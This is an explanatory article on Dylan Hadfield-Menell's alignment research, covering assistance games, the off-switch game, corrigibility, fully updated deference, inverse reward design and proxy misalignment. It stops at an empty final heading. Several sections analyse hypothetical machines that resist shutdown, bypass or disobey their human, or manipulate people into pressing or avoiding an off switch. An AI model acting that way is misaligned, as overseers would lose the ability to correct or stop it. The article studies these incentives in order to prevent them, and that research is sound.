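# Dylan Hadfield-Menell on value alignment, corrigibility incentives and robust unlearning

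## His career, his view of AI risk, and the assistance game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the goals its users or society actually have. Much of his work starts from the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a human and a machine both pursue the human's goal, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The machine has to learn the goal while it helps. His later research tests whether developers can remove harmful abilities from language models and whether outsiders can check the result.

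Hadfield-Menell came to AI safety from robotics. Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel supervised his PhD at Berkeley. He began there with integrated task and motion planning, which joins a symbolic plan (pick up the cup, go to the dining room) to the arm movements that carry it out without collisions. About a year in, as he recalled in Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, a May 2021 podcast interview, Russell returned from a sabbatical spent partly on AI safety. The two talked for another year before Hadfield-Menell made it his main research area. Drawing on an undergraduate course on the economics of incentives, he first framed it as a principal-agent problem, like that of an employer who must write a contract under which the employee's self-interest serves the firm. He moved to MIT as an assistant professor in the summer of 2021. His home page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*,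 now lists him as associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science and head of the Algorithmic Alignment Group.

### His view of the risk

"With AI systems, you often get what you can measure," he wrote for the Future of Life Institute's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a profile from his years as an assistant professor. He fears that more and more resources will go to things that are easy to measure, at the expense of things that aren't. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an undated interview for a research fellowship programme, he adds that a complete specification of human values is "unlikely, if not impossible", so a system may cause harm, even catastrophe, by optimising a goal that is slightly wrong. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to suck up as much dirt as possible. It does best by dumping its dirt on the clean floor and starting again. He usually works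 with a modest safety standard, that a mistake in the goal should leave people no worse off than having no robot.

He is more sceptical of the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. He does not rule it out, but he finds it "a good deal more questionable" than Good did, because intelligence has several competing dimensions and he has learned from experience to distrust intuition about it. He does expect AI systems to help improve one another, but through feedback across many organisations rather than inside a single machine. He told AI2050 that regulation can play a central part in shaping ethical standards for AI research and that he is wary of overly prescriptive rules for new technology, though he did not say which rules he would consider too prescriptive.

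### From reward functions to a shared game

The standard mathematics of AI planning does not allow for uncertainty about the goal. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. The planner looks for the behaviour with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually discounting later ones. Most of this can be checked against data, but somebody has to decide what the reward function counts as good, and the theory assumes that this decision has already been made correctly. Speaking in 2018 on the Future of Life Institute's *AIAP* podcast, Hadfield-Menell said this assumption had "put blinders on the field".

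Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a record of the behaviour that serves it. Used naively, it produces a robot that watches someone's morning routine and concludes that the robot should drink coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A deeper problem is that IRL treats the person as acting without regard to the robot's learning. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. If the person knew the robot was learning, she would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate.

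Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the observer a second player. A CIRL game has world states, one set of actions for the human and another for the robot, a transition rule, a discount factor, and a reward function with an unknown parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. Play goes like this:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which then stays fixed.
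2. At each step both players see the state of the world and choose an action. (In some versions they take turns.)
3. Each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, computed from the human's θ.
4. The world moves to its next state and the process repeats.

The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. Both arise because the human and the robot receive the same reward, which is higher when the robot knows θ.

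Cooperative games with private information are usually hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the human's only private information is the goal, θ, which is fixed at the outset. This lets the game be reduced to a planning problem for a single coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for choosing an action based on θ. When the human acts, the coordinator, who knows the rule, can work out which values of θ have become more likely, and so can the robot. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and its number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The best play from any point depends only on the current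 world state and the probabilities over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything about the past except its current belief about the goal.

The coordinator is a mathematical device. The solution is the best that two players could do if they agreed on their strategies beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human's strategy.

### Paperclips and staples

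Their smallest example shows why the human's part in the game matters. The human wants office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

If she maximises the value of her own output, as IRL assumes an expert will, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever it is above, and one of each only at exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If she made one of each, it would conclude that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50, because 90 of either kind would be worth only 45.

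Now let θ be 0.49, a very slight preference for staples.

| Human makes | Value now | Robot then makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on her own turn she gains 4.1 on the robot's. The "wrong" action is the better message.

Algebra gives the range of θ for which making one of each is her best choice. One paperclip and one staple are together worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1, so making one of each always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). One of each is at least as good as two staples when 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, or θ ≥ 41/92 (about 0.446). It is at least as good as two paperclips when 92θ ≤ 51, or θ ≤ 51/92 (about 0.554). The robot has no reason to change its replies once she plays this way, because two staples still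 indicate a θ well below one half and one of each still indicates a θ near the middle. Neither player can do better by switching, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium, unlike expert demonstration.

The gain from teaching is small in this example. It is at most about 5, it shrinks to zero at the ends of the range, and θ falls inside that range only 11% of the time. Averaged over the prior, teaching adds about 0.27 to an expected total of 69. The example proves that perfect expert behaviour can be the wrong way to teach, but it doesn't show whether the mistake ever causes a large loss.

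In a larger experiment in the same paper, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself, using a reward function inferred by IRL. The true reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the map, with random weights θ. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that square is. The teaching demonstrator picks a path that balances the reward along the way with how closely the path's feature totals match what the robot would expect from someone with that θ. In the paper's illustrated example, this path visits both good regions of the map.

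Across 500 random reward settings, with 3 features and with 10, teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure. The main measure was regret, the reward lost because the robot acts on its inferred goal instead of the true one. Two secondary measures compared the inferred reward with the true one, and on these the advantage was larger with 3 features. A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, and assuming moderate rationality worked best. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and if it assumes perfect behaviour, many different goals predict the same path.

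All of this evidence concerns an ideal pupil and an ideal teacher. The "human" was an algorithm with an exact model of how the robot would interpret its movements, which a person with a joystick doesn't have.

### Why not just write the goal down?

Daniel Filan raised a problem with assistance games when he interviewed Hadfield-Menell in June 2021 on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI risk. If the human knows θ and has a keyboard, Filan said, one equilibrium of the game is that she types out her reward function and the robot does everything else. He found this "kind of scary", which is reasonable, since it looks like the practice that assistance games were meant to replace.

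Hadfield-Menell accepted that this is a solution and described it as a code. The human encodes her preferences in symbols and the robot decodes them. She can send any symbols without giving up anything she wants, so the channel can carry an enormous amount of information. But if the robot decodes with a slightly different scheme, nothing limits how badly it may behave, and under many codes a small change would make it minimise what she wants. A demonstration carries less information, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, and the harm from a mistake bears some relation to the mistake's size. In his example, a person in a maze uses left and right moves as binary digits. She could spell out her preferences in any detail, but there are countless ways to turn preferences into digits, and somebody has to tell the robot which one she is using. This leaves the designer with what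 he called "a preference specification specification problem".

This is good engineering sense, but it does not answer Filan under the model's own assumptions. In a CIRL equilibrium both players know the code, so writing the goal down is optimal. Brittleness arises only when the robot is wrong about how the human communicates, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell seems to see this, since he then said he wanted to "step back from equilibria" and compare pairs of strategies, whether or not they are in equilibrium.

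*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to θ itself. A robot in an assistance game can be unsure which utility function the human has, but not whether she has one. If some values cannot be weighed on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then the robot is estimating something that does not exist. Hadfield-Menell had already told Filan that the model is "wrong but perhaps useful". θ can be read as a deep account of a person's welfare, which she can hardly observe at the start, or as how she feels today, which will change. With Lawrence Chan and others, he has studied a variant called the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which the human discovers her own θ by trying things. For example, if she has never tried tea or coffee, her first choice between them reveals very little about which she prefers. This variant drops the assumption that people know what they want from the beginning,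 but it still assumes that θ exists, so Berlin's objection still applies.

He claims less for the framework than either objection might suggest. On AXRP, he said that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool and that building a current system as the solution to one "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own" (x-risk is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). A system powerful enough to be a threat would have to track its uncertainty about goals far better than the inference methods of 2021 allowed. The model can show where communication is insufficient. If even the best possible play leaves the robot ignorant of something that matters, the system needs more contact with people before anyone deploys it. He and his colleagues have used the game to study when a machine has reason to let people switch it off, and what a robot should do when its stated reward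 omits something.

### Larger games

After the reduction to one agent, the coordinator still had to choose at every step among all possible rules for the human, each of which assigns an action to every possible goal. With 5 human actions and 10 possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, nearly ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, removed this obstacle in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A planner that works backwards from the end of the game has already computed the robot's response to each human action, so it can find the human's best action for each goal and discard every other rule. This made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster. The humans in these games also no longer had to be perfectly rational, as long as they chose in a known way based on how good each action was. Even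 so, published games stayed tiny for years, with around ten possible goals or fewer.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the assistance game to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The team, which includes Russell and Dragan but not Hadfield-Menell, built a game in the style of Minecraft in which the human wants a particular house and the assistant cannot see the blueprint. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped slightly, but the team warns that this is no longer an assistance game and might give the assistant a reason to keep the human from building.

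AssistanceZero uses one part of a neural network to predict the finished house and another to predict the human's next action. A separate search procedure, adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero, plans with both predictions. Its model of the human combines search with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. Working with that simulated human on houses outside the training set, the assistant built about 26% of the structure and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and saved around four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They liked how AssistanceZero responded to correction, since it would remove the other misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

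Laidlaw and colleagues offer this as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and so can reward answers that only look good. They did not compare the two directly, because RLHF does not fit the building game easily. For chatbots, they propose treating messages as moves, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging at the end whether the assistant accomplished it. The assistant would then have reason to ask questions, but its incentive to deceive would shrink only to the extent that the judge is hard to fool.

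Hadfield-Menell's own approach to language models changes the goal instead of the solver. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared that August as *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, replaces the fixed θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink during a conversation. A shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" when the assistant asks. The reward is the number of current goals satisfied. This is crude because avoiding an allergen counts no more than getting a favourite brand.

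Exact inference over such a space is infeasible, so their method, GOOD, has a language model propose candidate sets of goals, drop unlikely ones and, in one version, compare pairs of sets to see which better fits the dialogue. These comparisons give each set an estimated probability, and the assistant acts on the likely sets or asks about the doubtful ones. In grocery shopping, a simulated household and coding, GOOD matched users' intentions better than baselines that did not track goals explicitly. The users were simulated, and language models did most of the grading, with human ratings as a check. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or converges, so the guarantees of the 2016 game do not apply to it.

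Work in 2026 has tried to recover some of them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which a human who teaches and a robot that expects teaching settle the goal in a single step, and the rest of the game can then be solved exactly. They demonstrate this on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats repeated play with a new goal each round. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is closer to present-day assistants and uses the framework to decide when a language model should stop and ask its user what a request means. In its tests, the assistant was deliberately given a somewhat inaccurate model of the simulated user.

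## When a machine has reason to let itself be switched off

A machine that asks before it acts gives people a chance to stop it. It may have good reason not to ask, because a machine that is off cannot achieve any goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell recalled that other AI researchers often missed this point when Russell raised it. Some argued that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues replied in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) with a one-round assistance game that shows when the incentive to resist arises and when it goes away.

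### Act, switch off or wait

The robot has one possible action, worth U to the human. U can be positive or negative. She knows its value, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing her. Both then receive U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

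The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of its other two options. When Δ is positive, the robot does best by waiting and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot keeps every good outcome and turns every bad one into 0. Neither acting nor switching off can do better, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both benefit and harm, even if it is nearly sure that the action helps.

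As an illustration, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 2 = 4 on average. Waiting for a rational human yields 6, because she stops the action when it would be harmful, so Δ = 2. If she instead chooses wrongly a quarter of the time, she lets through three quarters of the possible gain (4.5) and a quarter of the possible loss (−0.5). Waiting is then worth 4, the same as acting, and Δ = 0. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her.

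Only a robot that is certain what its action is worth must believe the human to be perfectly rational before it has reason to let her switch it off. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it learns nothing from her answer, and any chance of a mistaken "no" is a reason not to ask. The uncertain robot in the illustration can tolerate mistakes up to one time in four. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it has to do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

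The robot can gain from waiting only if the human's choice depends on U. If the robot believes the human will switch it off with a fixed probability, whatever it is about to do, then waiting is a gamble between acting and being off, and it cannot be worth more than the better of those two options.

### What the incentive depends on

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive has an exact formula:

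Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, as a function of its value U, and π̇ is the slope of that function. E[π̇] averages the slope over the robot's belief about U, so it measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. Multiplying by σ² gives her judgement more weight when the robot is less sure. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is the expected loss from those corrections if they were independent of U.

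Suppose the robot's belief is a bell curve with the same mean (4) and variance (54) as the earlier illustration. If the human is rational, the first term is about 2.53 and the second about 1.17, so Δ is about 1.36. As her choices become more random, the slope flattens, the first term shrinks and Δ eventually turns negative. If μ is zero, the second term is also zero, and the robot should ask anyone whose judgement is better than chance.

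The bell curve is a convenient assumption. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends only on five statistics.

Since Δ grows with σ², a designer could raise it by making the robot very unsure on purpose, but too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of what its customer wants. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Past that point it waited more readily but did less good, because a robot that knows almost nothing about someone's preferences cannot pick out an action worth proposing. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for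 the approach, since people most want to oversee the systems with the most options.

### Following orders or working out what someone wants

The off-switch game has one round, and the robot's uncertainty is given at the start. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a longer game in which the robot learns from the human's orders. In each round the human orders one of ten actions, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. She sometimes orders the wrong action, but she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

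A robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys, and strictly better if the human ever errs. This is almost true by definition, because always obeying is one of the strategies open to it. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. A more error-prone human leaves the robot more room to improve on her orders in the end, but it learns from her more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

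All this assumes that the robot knows which features matter. When Milli and colleagues hid some of them, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes the human would have been better off if it had always obeyed. For example, a robot with no notion of fragility that is told to carry a vase the long way round would take the order for a mistake and go the short way. Giving the robot irrelevant extra features did much less harm. It obeyed more than it needed to at first and gradually learned to ignore the extra features.

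Milli and colleagues also describe a way to check whether the robot is missing a feature. A robot that estimates the weights by choosing those that make her orders most probable will follow her first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. If it would often overrule her orders when judging each as if it were the first, it is probably missing a feature. Their robot obeys ten orders, checks each of them in this way, and keeps obeying if too many fail. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

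Filan told Hadfield-Menell that this "calculated deference" made him nervous, since some mistakes can't be undone, and that he would rather have a robot that simply complies. Hadfield-Menell answered that the choice depends on how well the designers have identified the relevant features. He would let a self-driving car use its own judgement, because a passenger who suddenly takes over needs time to work out what is happening on the road. Where designers are less sure of the features, he would have the robot simply defer for a long initial period. He conceded that a robot cannot always tell from behaviour alone whether a puzzling order is a human error or a sign of something the robot has missed.

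### Errors the robot does not know about

The term corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The paper's standard requires more than leaving an off switch alone. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with correction, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they are broken, and ensures that any new system it builds does the same.

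One attempted solution was to reward an agent for shutting down when somebody presses its off button. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned makes it indifferent to being shut down, but then it has no reason to keep the button working.

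On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that this model has no human for the agent to learn from. Indifference is then the best anyone can hope for, because the agent already has all the information about its goal that it will ever get. This explains why the two papers reach different results, but it does not address another argument in the 2015 paper, about a machine that does learn from people. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing their displeasure. The machine would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but no reason to let anyone stop it from drugging them.

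Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical case. A robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky path is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and computes 2 + 52θ instead. That robot takes the risky path regardless of what the human orders or what it has learned about θ. In 5% of all cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so it takes a path worth −50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Nothing the human does can make up for this loss, because the payoff is never more than 2.

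Adding an off switch to the risky path does not change the outcome, because the faulty robot treats an order to stop as evidence about θ and calculates that no value of θ makes stopping the better choice. If programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told, however, the human can order the safe path and then a shutdown. Sound robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works. Carey wants the switch to depend on as little else as possible. It should be a small module that programmers can verify and that can override the rest of the system, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

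The 2016 theorem does not cover such cases because it assumes the robot's probabilities about U are correct. The warning sign from *Should Robots be Obedient?* also misses some errors. In another of Carey's examples, a robot predicts its owner's orders perfectly but cannot tell two actions apart, and it always carries out the worse of the two.

Hadfield-Menell did not take up Carey's paper when he discussed the off switch on AXRP. He did concede the general danger, saying that a robot with missing features can end up "confidently wrong", and his work on inverse reward design partly addresses errors in a stated reward. The off-switch theorem is closely related to a result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI system may not value learning at all, and that one that does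 may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

### Nothing left to learn

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges at the end that the robot in its model can learn about its goal only from what the human does with the switch. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

MIRI's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Suppose a machine thinks that one of three goals is the right one and that people know which. It begins to pursue one of them, sees its programmers walking towards the switch, and infers that it has chosen wrongly. If it lets them switch it off, people will pursue the right goal themselves. But it would do better to stay on, work out the right goal from what people do, and pursue it more effectively than they could. If it can foresee this, it has reason to resist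 from the start. Designers can't solve the problem by making people's behaviour uninformative, because then the machine couldn't learn from the walk towards the switch that it had chosen wrongly.

The machine's final goal depends on the rule its designers gave it for turning evidence into goals. Nobody needs the switch if that rule leads to the right goal, but otherwise the machine ends up with a wrong goal and no remaining reason to listen to people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, so it will listen to people only about that.

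Filan put a version of this objection to Hadfield-Menell, who gave three answers. He said that people's preferences may drift, so there may always be more to learn. He also said that if the designers set up the inference correctly and no uncertainty remains, the machine doesn't need an off switch. Finally, he said that building systems whose behaviour tends towards that of a fully rational agent "is probably a mistake". The first answer works only if the machine's model allows for drift. The second assumes that the designers set up the inference correctly, and MIRI's worry is that they won't have. The third is the strongest, but it concedes that the off-switch game describes an incentive, though one worth understanding, in a kind of agent that people probably shouldn't build.

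### When the machine knows more than the human

Deference can fail even with a correct prior and a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, studies a game in which each player can see things the other cannot. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and shutting the assistant down is worth 0.

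| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she cannot tell whether the assistant's code is old or new. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that any code it asks about is new, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which raises the average to 7/4.

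Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without checking with her. Her extra information allows a better division of labour, which in this case involves less asking. The assistant can always defer without loss if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it has all her information already.

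Bypassing the human in these games serves her interests by construction, as the shared payoff defines them. It becomes a worry when the payoff leaves out something she cares about. Garber and colleagues also cite earlier work by Freedman and Gleave, who found that the original results hold only if getting human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. In the illustration with Δ = 2, the machine would have no incentive to ask a question if asking reduced the payoff by more than 2.

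One response is to stop relying on uncertainty to produce deference. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks with bounds that allow for small errors in learning the objectives, but not for one as large as Carey's sign error in the deference objective.

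### How hard is the problem?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies with an argument much like Hadfield-Menell's. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request to stop is good evidence that carrying on will be disastrous, so an agent with any regard for people's preferences should revise its plans when it receives one. Thorstad calls this "one standard solution" and argues that an existential catastrophe would require a machine that was badly mistaken about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

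Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way because of a single sign error. So the two sides disagree about how likely such a consequential error is to survive testing, and neither can settle this with its mathematics. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current language models usually stop when told to, but none of the seven tested did so in every scenario.

Thorstad also objects that some remedies make agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a grid game where agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown, the trained agents choose more or less at random whether to press it, then collect what they can in the time they have. They have no motive to resist shutdown, but they also pass up coins that a little more time would have brought them,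 and Thorstad shows that adding coins can make this loss arbitrarily large. The uncertain robot in the off-switch game avoids this loss, provided that its doubts match the evidence and it loses nothing by asking.

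## What happens when the stated goal leaves something out

The off-switch results depend on a robot whose uncertainty about its goal matches the evidence. Most AI systems have no such uncertainty. They maximise the designer's reward function as written, even in situations the designer never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should instead treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and as good evidence only for the situations she had in mind.

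### A robot meets lava

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that achieves this on maps of dirt and grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her reward gives it is accidental, and a robot that maximizes the reward as written may drive straight in.

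A robot that uses inverse reward design (IRD) assumes Alice chose her reward because it leads to good behaviour on the maps she was thinking of. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the lack of a penalty tells the robot nothing. The update rule is:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Alice wrote the weights w̃ for the training environment M̃, and w is one candidate for the weights she really wants. φ̃ is the vector of average feature totals for the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so w gains probability only if her reward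 does well under w compared with the alternatives.

No path in training crosses lava, so this formula multiplies lava's weight by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z̃. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward doesn't change its belief about lava.

A robot that is unsure about lava may still cross it. Suppose it thinks lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample many possible reward weights from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, probably because a single sample that penalises lava is then enough to keep the robot out. When the worst case is taken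 over the whole path, one sample has to be right about every terrain.

The experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" (IRD) used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it avoided the lava more often with IRD than when it followed its stated goal literally. IRD also helped when two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava. One sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, and the IRD robot went to a target that both recognised.

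In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. IRD still worked about as well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. When she trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on the labels, every method did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Finding Z̃ takes a lot of computation because each term requires solving a planning problem, and the robot needs Z̃ for every candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sampled a few alternative rewards or had the robot compute how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, treat that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods still require explicit planning, which was practical on small grids.

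More fundamentally, the robot can consider only goals that its features can express. If it sees terrain as red, green and blue values, there may be no weighted sum of the three that matches what Alice wants. IRD also doesn't protect against errors in the inference itself, like the sign error in Carey's example. And worst-case planning makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea.

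### Why an incomplete goal eventually does harm

IRD assumes that the written reward works at least where the designer tested it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that always leave out something people care about. In its model, L attributes describe the world, and the human wants more of each. A joint constraint means that, beyond some point, increasing one attribute reduces another. The robot's goal is a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. The robot raises the proxy step by step, by any method, until the proxy can go no higher.

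In one example, the amounts of two goods, x₁ and x₂, must sum to 10. The human's true utility is ln x₁ + ln x₂, but the proxy counts only x₁.

| x₁ (the proxy) | x₂ (left out) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the robot helps, because the human has too little x₁. Utility peaks at (5, 5), returns to its starting level at (8, 2), and then falls without limit as x₂ approaches zero. The proxy rises the whole way, so watching it would not reveal when utility starts to fall.

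Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general. Choose any level of utility, however low, and the robot will eventually push the human down to it or below, whichever attributes the proxy counts. The guarantee has two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. Strongly diminishing returns are the typical cause. If the two goods were perfect substitutes, worth x₁ + x₂, the condition would fail, and swapping one for the other would do no harm.
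- Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If a law kept x₂ at 3 or more, the robot would stop at (7, 3), where utility is 3.04 and the human is better off than at the start.

The second condition matters most for real systems, because laws, competitors and angry customers set floors. Real optimisers also stop short of the limit. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a proxy to turn harmful under enough pressure, but a company can't use it to work out how much pressure that is or how large the loss will be.

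Adding something to the stated goal can also be dangerous. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives the agent one twentieth of the final goal's reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to a long stretch without reward afterwards, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate state forever.

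### Two remedies

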